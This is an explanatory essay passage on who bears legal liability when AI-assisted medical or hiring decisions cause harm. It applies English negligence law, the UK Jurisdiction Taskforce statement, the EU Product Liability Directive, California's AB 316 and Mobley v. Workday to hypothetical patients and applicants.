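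Once the rules apply, Article 86 will also give people a right to an explanation when a company or authority bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right will still apply when a person took part in the decision, so April could use it against Herbert's employer even if Herbert was careful. Until then, she has a special right to an explanation in the EU only if she can show that the software's ranking was itself the decision.

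## Who pays when an AI-assisted decision does harm

A regulator can fine a company that breaks the EU AI Act's oversight rules, but the fine doesn't go to the person the system harmed. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes that the Act doesn't deal with private claims for damages, so that person usually has to sue under other law.

Suppose a radiologist at an English public hospital reads a chest scan using AI software. The software reports nothing suspicious, she agrees, and the patient, Owen, goes home. A year later, doctors find a tumour that was visible on the scan, and by then it is too late to cure him. Owen could sue the radiologist, the hospital trust that employs her, or the company that made the software.

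England has no general statute on liability for AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The taskforce concluded that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most cases where AI causes harm that nobody intended. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects them to find it persuasive.

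### The radiologist

To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, Owen has to prove that:

1. she owed him a duty of care;
2. she failed to take reasonable care;
3. he would probably have avoided the injury if she had taken care.

Every clinician who uses AI to diagnose a patient owes that patient a duty of care. To decide whether a doctor has breached that duty, English courts use the *Bolam* test, under which doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a clinician who doesn't understand the tool well enough, or doesn't properly oversee its output, risks being found negligent.

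So if the radiologist approved the result without looking at the scan, Owen should win on this point. If she read the scan properly and had good reason to agree with the software, she wasn't negligent, and his claim against her fails even though the software was wrong. This defence is the legal counterpart of the excuse that Baum and colleagues give Herbert.

Owen can also lose a claim against a careless radiologist. If she never looked, but most careful radiologists would have missed the tumour too, her carelessness probably made no difference. If a careful radiologist would have seen it, he still has to show that earlier treatment would probably have cured him. He can recover full compensation for losing the cure if the treatment cures 60 percent of patients like him, but he gets nothing for the lost chance if it cures 40 percent. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Gregg v Scott* in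 2005, when a delayed diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 percent.

The radiologist could also be negligent for not using AI, for example, the taskforce says, if the system is effective at finding cancerous tumours. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, in its reply to the draft statement, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), calls a similar example too simple. It argues that failing to use a cutting-edge tool is unlikely to be negligent until large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. This seems right, because *Bolam* compares a doctor with other responsible doctors, and few of them adopt a tool as soon as it exists.

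Radiologists therefore risk a lawsuit whether they follow the software, overrule it or don't use it, and mock jurors were harshest on one who missed a bleed that AI had found. But *Bolam* allows for disagreement, since one responsible doctor may accept a recommendation that another rejects. A radiologist is in a much better position if she writes down what she saw and why she agreed with the software than if the only record is her click to accept its recommendation.

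Even if Owen wins, she probably won't pay him herself. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, said in its 2026 guidance that its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI. If staff are treating NHS patients in the course of their employment, the schemes apply even when they use AI in ways their hospital hasn't approved. The schemes don't cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence.

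Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who bear the legal consequences of an AI system's mistakes because they make the final decision. The NHS schemes mostly remove the financial risk for employees. But a radiologist may still face a complaint to her professional regulator, and the record will name her as the person who missed the tumour.

### The hospital

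The hospital employs the radiologist, so it is vicariously liable for her work and has to pay if she was negligent. It can't be vicariously liable for the software, because software is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong.

The final statement adds a second route that the draft didn't discuss. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes one remains liable even after giving the work to someone else. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) connects this to *Woodland v Essex*. A ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, and the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty.

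A hospital owes its patients a duty of this kind. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's reasoning that diagnosis is an integral part of the care a hospital has agreed to provide. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool therefore can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the hospital could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps itself.

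This helps Owen if the radiologist was careful but the developer wasn't. The outcome is less clear if both were careful. A non-delegable duty normally makes one party answer for another's lack of care, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Woodland*, the authority would not have been liable if the lesson had gone wrong without any negligence. If a court treated the software's error as a failure of care, the hospital would have to pay for mistakes that no person could have prevented, which would come close to strict liability. A more cautious court would require that somebody had been negligent, and Owen would lose.

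NHS Resolution thinks it "far more likely" that patients will sue the treating NHS organisation than the developer or manufacturer. The hospital is easier to identify, owes the patient a clear duty and has cover. If it pays Owen, it can try to recover some of the money from the software company under their contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The Act applies only if the company was also liable to Owen for the same damage, so the contract matters most when the company has no such liability. NHS Resolution therefore tells hospitals to make sure their contracts set out how the hospital can recover its costs and require manufacturers to hold adequate indemnity cover.

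A hospital may not be able to get those terms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to notice risks. A bad contract doesn't reduce what the hospital owes Owen, but it can leave the health service paying for a mistake that only the developer could have corrected.

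### The company that made the software

Owen can sue the developer for negligence, but he must first show that it owed him a duty of care. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect. The radiologist might therefore be responsible for obvious errors and the developer for hidden ones.

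The company that made the underlying general-purpose model is usually less likely to be liable. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that such companies will generally face less risk of liability when harm results from uses they couldn't foresee or that others didn't test adequately.

Owen would also have to show that the developer was careless. Since nobody writes a learning system's decision rules by hand, the taskforce expects courts to look at its training data and how the developer tested its outputs. If a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the tool went wrong, the claim may fail. English law therefore recognises the case philosophers call a responsibility gap, and the patient may get nothing.

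Product liability could close this gap because, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer has to pay for injuries that a defective product causes even if the producer wasn't at fault. But the taskforce thinks the Act usually covers software only when it is part of a physical product. Owen might therefore have a claim if the company sold its software inside a scanner, but probably not if the hospital downloaded the same software. It is hard to defend a rule that makes compensation depend on how the software reached the hospital.

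The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, has proposed removing this distinction. Its *Product liability* provisionally recommends that "product" should include software and AI systems, however they reach the buyer. It also proposes a presumption of defect, which the defendant could rebut, and a way of sharing risk when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

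Strict liability would still require a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool that never misses a tumour. If the company said its tool misses 5 percent of tumours, and it does, one missed tumour is not enough to show a defect. If the tool misses 5 percent overall but 20 percent in women, and the company never mentioned this, a female patient would have a much better argument that it is defective.

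### Who has the evidence

Suppose the tool should have missed 5 percent of tumours like Owen's, and an expert finds that it misses 12 percent. Owen has good evidence of a defect, but he also has to show that the defect caused his injury. Of every 12 tumours the tool misses, it would have missed 5 even if it had worked as promised. The probability that the defect made the difference is 7/12, or about 58 percent, which is enough if the court accepts the calculation. If the tool misses only 9 percent, the probability is 4/9, or about 44 percent, and Owen loses even though the tool misses nearly twice as many tumours as it should.

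He couldn't run this test himself. It requires hundreds of scans with known tumours and the version of the software that read his scan, which the company may have replaced since. The evidence he needs is in several places:

| Who has it | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Owen | His medical records and his injury |
| Radiologist | What she saw on the scan and why she agreed |
| Hospital | Which version it used, how it trained staff, earlier complaints |
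| Developer | Training data, test results, known errors, old versions |

The hospital owes Owen the clearest duty, but it doesn't have the developer's test results, so it may not know whether the software was defective. It too needs this evidence if it wants to recover what it pays him. NHS Resolution tells hospitals to record which tools and versions they are using at any time. These records would at least show which software to test.

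*AI Arriving?*, by the healthcare law firm Capsticks, warns that disclosure of commercially sensitive information isn't straightforward and that claimants will probably need a wide range of costly experts. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers adds that lawyers who accept such a case will take a large risk, so injured people may struggle to find a lawyer. Most patients whose claims fail for lack of evidence may therefore never appear in court statistics.

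The taskforce offers several answers. Courts can judge a claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove, for example because a developer didn't record inputs it should have. Experts may also be able to fill a gap in the evidence by experimenting with the software. But the first answer doesn't help Owen if the records are missing for an innocent reason, and the second requires access to the software.

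Courts sometimes relax the test for causation too. In *Fairchild*, several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed a cancer caused by it. Nobody could tell which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. On that approach, a 44 percent probability of causation could be enough for Owen to win. The taskforce says only that the opacity of AI "might" lead a court to relax the test in a similar way, and English courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow.

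A different principle applies when several careless parties contribute to the same damage. A claimant may then need to show only that each contributed materially, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this couldn't apply to AI. It would help Owen if, say, a developer's untested update and a hospital's poor training each delayed his treatment, but not if he can show only that the software was wrong.

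Injury lawyers also feared that a court might treat what a system had learned for itself as a new cause, which would break the link between the developer's choices and the harm. The taskforce responds by comparing AI with a child. If an adult carelessly gives a child the means to do damage, the child's deliberate act doesn't usually relieve the adult of liability. On this view, a system's autonomy is no reason to excuse its developer.

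The taskforce is largely right in its main claim that existing principles can answer most questions about AI harm. But a principle that would compensate Owen if he could prove a defect is of little use to him when the evidence is on the developer's servers. The exclusion of stand-alone software is also a gap in the rules themselves, as the Law Commission's proposals imply. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The critics have the stronger case about diagnostic software, at least until Parliament changes the law or courts show that they will require developers to hand over the evidence.

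### The EU's new product rules

The EU has already made the change that the Law Commission is considering. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Software counts as a product, including AI software that customers download or use online. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control.

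If Owen had been injured in an EU hospital by software covered by the directive, his claim against the manufacturer would go like this:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets, but the manufacturer can't refuse simply because it has some.
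3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective. It also does so if the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the software was defective and Owen's injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If the case is so technically complex that he still faces excessive difficulties, he needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.

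The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The fifth step will probably matter most in countries such as Germany, where a claimant ordinarily has to fully convince the judge. It may add less in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

The directive also prevents the manufacturer from paying less because somebody else contributed to the harm. If the software was defective and the radiologist approved its result without looking, the manufacturer still owes Owen the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital. This rule is important for decision-support systems because they always involve a person whom the manufacturer could otherwise blame.

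But in most cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is hard to prove, because the company's own ignorance is not enough. Even so, Owen still gets no compensation for some of the errors that worry philosophers most.

The directive also covers only death, personal injury, and damage to property or data, with some exceptions for professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. April couldn't use the directive to claim compensation for losing a job to a biased ranking.

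In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people with other kinds of loss. It covered claims that depend on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

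That directive would probably have done little for April or Owen anyway. Its preamble excluded harm that results from a human assessment and a human act when AI has only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a person, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. April can easily trace her rejection to Herbert, but she still doesn't know whether he or the vendor was at fault.

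Some politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split over the idea in October. If lawmakers try again, they should reconsider the exclusion for advice, since many important systems are designed to advise.

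### California and the Workday case

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that they didn't cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 therefore rules out the crude argument for responsibility gaps, that a machine's autonomy is enough to excuse the people behind it. It doesn't rule out Matthias's more careful argument, which depends on what the manufacturer and operator could predict and control. To hold anybody liable, Owen would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and AB 316 wouldn't give him the developer's test results.

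A lawsuit in the same state, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Chang describes the case in *Algorithm as Agent*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

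US employment discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that Workday became the agent of companies that handed it part of their hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. She reasoned that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

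This kind of claim suits April well, because she wouldn't have to prove that Herbert knew about the bias. An employer can defend itself by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, but not by showing that its recruiters were sincere. Discrimination law can therefore give her a remedy even in the version of the case where Baum and colleagues excuse Herbert from blame.

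Workday's status as an agent is harder to establish. An agent normally acts under someone else's control, and employers can't inspect Workday's rules or watch them being applied. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control the software, even if they rarely exercise it, because they can reconfigure it, audit its results, override individual decisions or end the contract. The power to reconfigure the software and override its results is better evidence of control than the right to end the contract, which proves little because customers have it with almost any supplier.

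Chang would hold vendors liable if they substantively take part in decisions, but not if they only provide a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone. Under this test, a vendor whose software recommends excluding April would be liable, even though Herbert decides. But Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court emphasised allegations of fully automated decisions without meaningful human oversight. A vendor whose customers actually review each recommendation could argue that the court's reasoning doesn't apply to it.

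In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026, in its latest reported ruling, the court largely refused to dismiss Mobley's amended claims, according to Fellows (2026). Duane Morris, a law firm, stresses that this is not a final ruling on the merits. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

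The court has also ordered Workday to produce its customer list. Applicants often can't tell which employers used the software, so the list could bring those employers into the dispute. The employers might then try to recover from Workday whatever they had to pay, much as an English hospital might from its supplier.

### What a payment leaves open

Someone can owe compensation without being to blame, or the reverse. A manufacturer may have to pay Owen under the EU directive even if nobody is to blame. A radiologist who never looked at the scan owes him no compensation if a careful reader would also have missed the tumour, but he could reasonably resent her for taking that risk with him.

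These results are acceptable if liability law is meant to spread the cost of injuries. It makes sense for a company that profits from thousands of scans to pay for the few its software gets wrong, and a patient who needs care shouldn't have to wait for someone to be found at fault. But when an indemnity scheme pays, the people who could have prevented the error may hardly notice unless their hospital or insurer requires changes.

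Owen may also want an apology and an explanation. Lang and colleagues want clinicians to take responsibility in this way. Apologising is less risky in England than it might be elsewhere, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. Health providers also have a legal duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents, give a true account of all the facts the provider knows, and apologise. The hospital can therefore tell Owen that software read his scan and the radiologist agreed with it.
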